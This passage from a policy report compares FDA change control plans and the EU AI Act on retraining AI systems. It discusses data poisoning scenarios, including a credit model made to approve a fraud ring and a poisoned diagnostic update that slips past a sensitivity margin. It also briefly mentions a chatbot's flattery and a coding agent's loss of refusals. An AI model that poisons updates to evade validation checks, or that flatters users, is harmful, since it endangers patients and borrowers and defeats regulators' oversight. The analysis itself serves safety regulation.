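| Deliberate poisoning | FDA asks what controls prevent the malicious addition or deletion of data | Providers need protective measures where appropriate |
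| Restoring an old version | FDA asks whether the plan has criteria for rollback | The provider must correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies, but rollback is not specifically required |
| A significant change outside the plan | Usually a new submission | A new assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |

Rules about modifications do not cover drift caused by a change in patients or borrowers, because the product stays the same. Both regulatory systems therefore depend on monitoring to detect it. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that a separate 2025 FDA draft guidance discusses plans for detecting such shifts after a device goes on sale.

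Poisoning is harder to classify because a poisoned update can look like a planned one. Suppose someone corrupts a hospital's records and the manufacturer retrains its model on them, as its plan allows. If the new model passes every test, the manufacturer has no reason to stop the release or contact FDA. If the manufacturer discovers the corruption later, the update probably counts as a departure from the plan, since FDA's examples of departures include data management failures.

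The result under the EU AI Act is probably similar. Even if a provider planned to retrain the model every month, it did not plan for the model to start approving a fraud ring's applications. If that change affects compliance, it seems to be a substantial modification. In practice, the provider would do better to restore the old version than to seek a new assessment of the poisoned one.

The Act is more explicit than FDA about poisoning, and its duty will be binding. FDA's question about malicious data is one of dozens in an appendix that manufacturers can adapt to their device. But FDA reviews the answers before it authorises a plan, while a credit-scoring provider under the Act judges its own defences. Public documents give only a rough idea of how much attention device makers give the problem. In the 2024 sample, 91 of 168 device summaries mentioned cybersecurity.

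### Can a plan made in advance keep learning safe?

Supporters of change plans argue that freezing a model has its own dangers. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a single approval poorly suits a system that learns from new data, because traditional validation assumes the product will stay the same. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society also warns that separate reviews could delay improvements for patients.

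Fibresolve gives this argument some support because IMVARIA changed the device and showed that any loss of accuracy was small. The 2019 simulations provide more support because approval policies limited gradual decline in them, but they assumed that new data resemble the old, and an attacker could violate that assumption.

The main objection is that people can plan tests only for harms they have imagined. GPT-4o's flattery and the coding agent's loss of refusals both followed changes that had looked useful. A plan for either product could have listed the change ("learn from ratings", "remember useful strategies") without mentioning its effect. Neither product was a medical device, and a narrow diagnostic model can fail in fewer ways than a chatbot.

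A planned test can miss a harmful change even in a diagnostic model. Suppose a poisoned update made Fibresolve miss every case in a group that makes up 10% of patients with the disease. Version 1 finds 41% of cases, so if it did equally well in that group, overall sensitivity would fall by about four points. If the ten-point margin were the only check, the update would probably pass. The fixed target for sensitivity might stop it, and so might a test of that group, but only if the test included enough of those patients.

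The objection is therefore strongest against plans that allow open-ended learning from the public, and weaker against occasional updates that use checked data. A plan can also limit unforeseen harm by restricting who supplies training data, capping how much one hospital contributes, requiring a person to release each version, and setting the conditions for rollback. FDA already asks about several of these controls, but a manufacturer that wanted its device to learn automatically would have to give up at least the human release decision.
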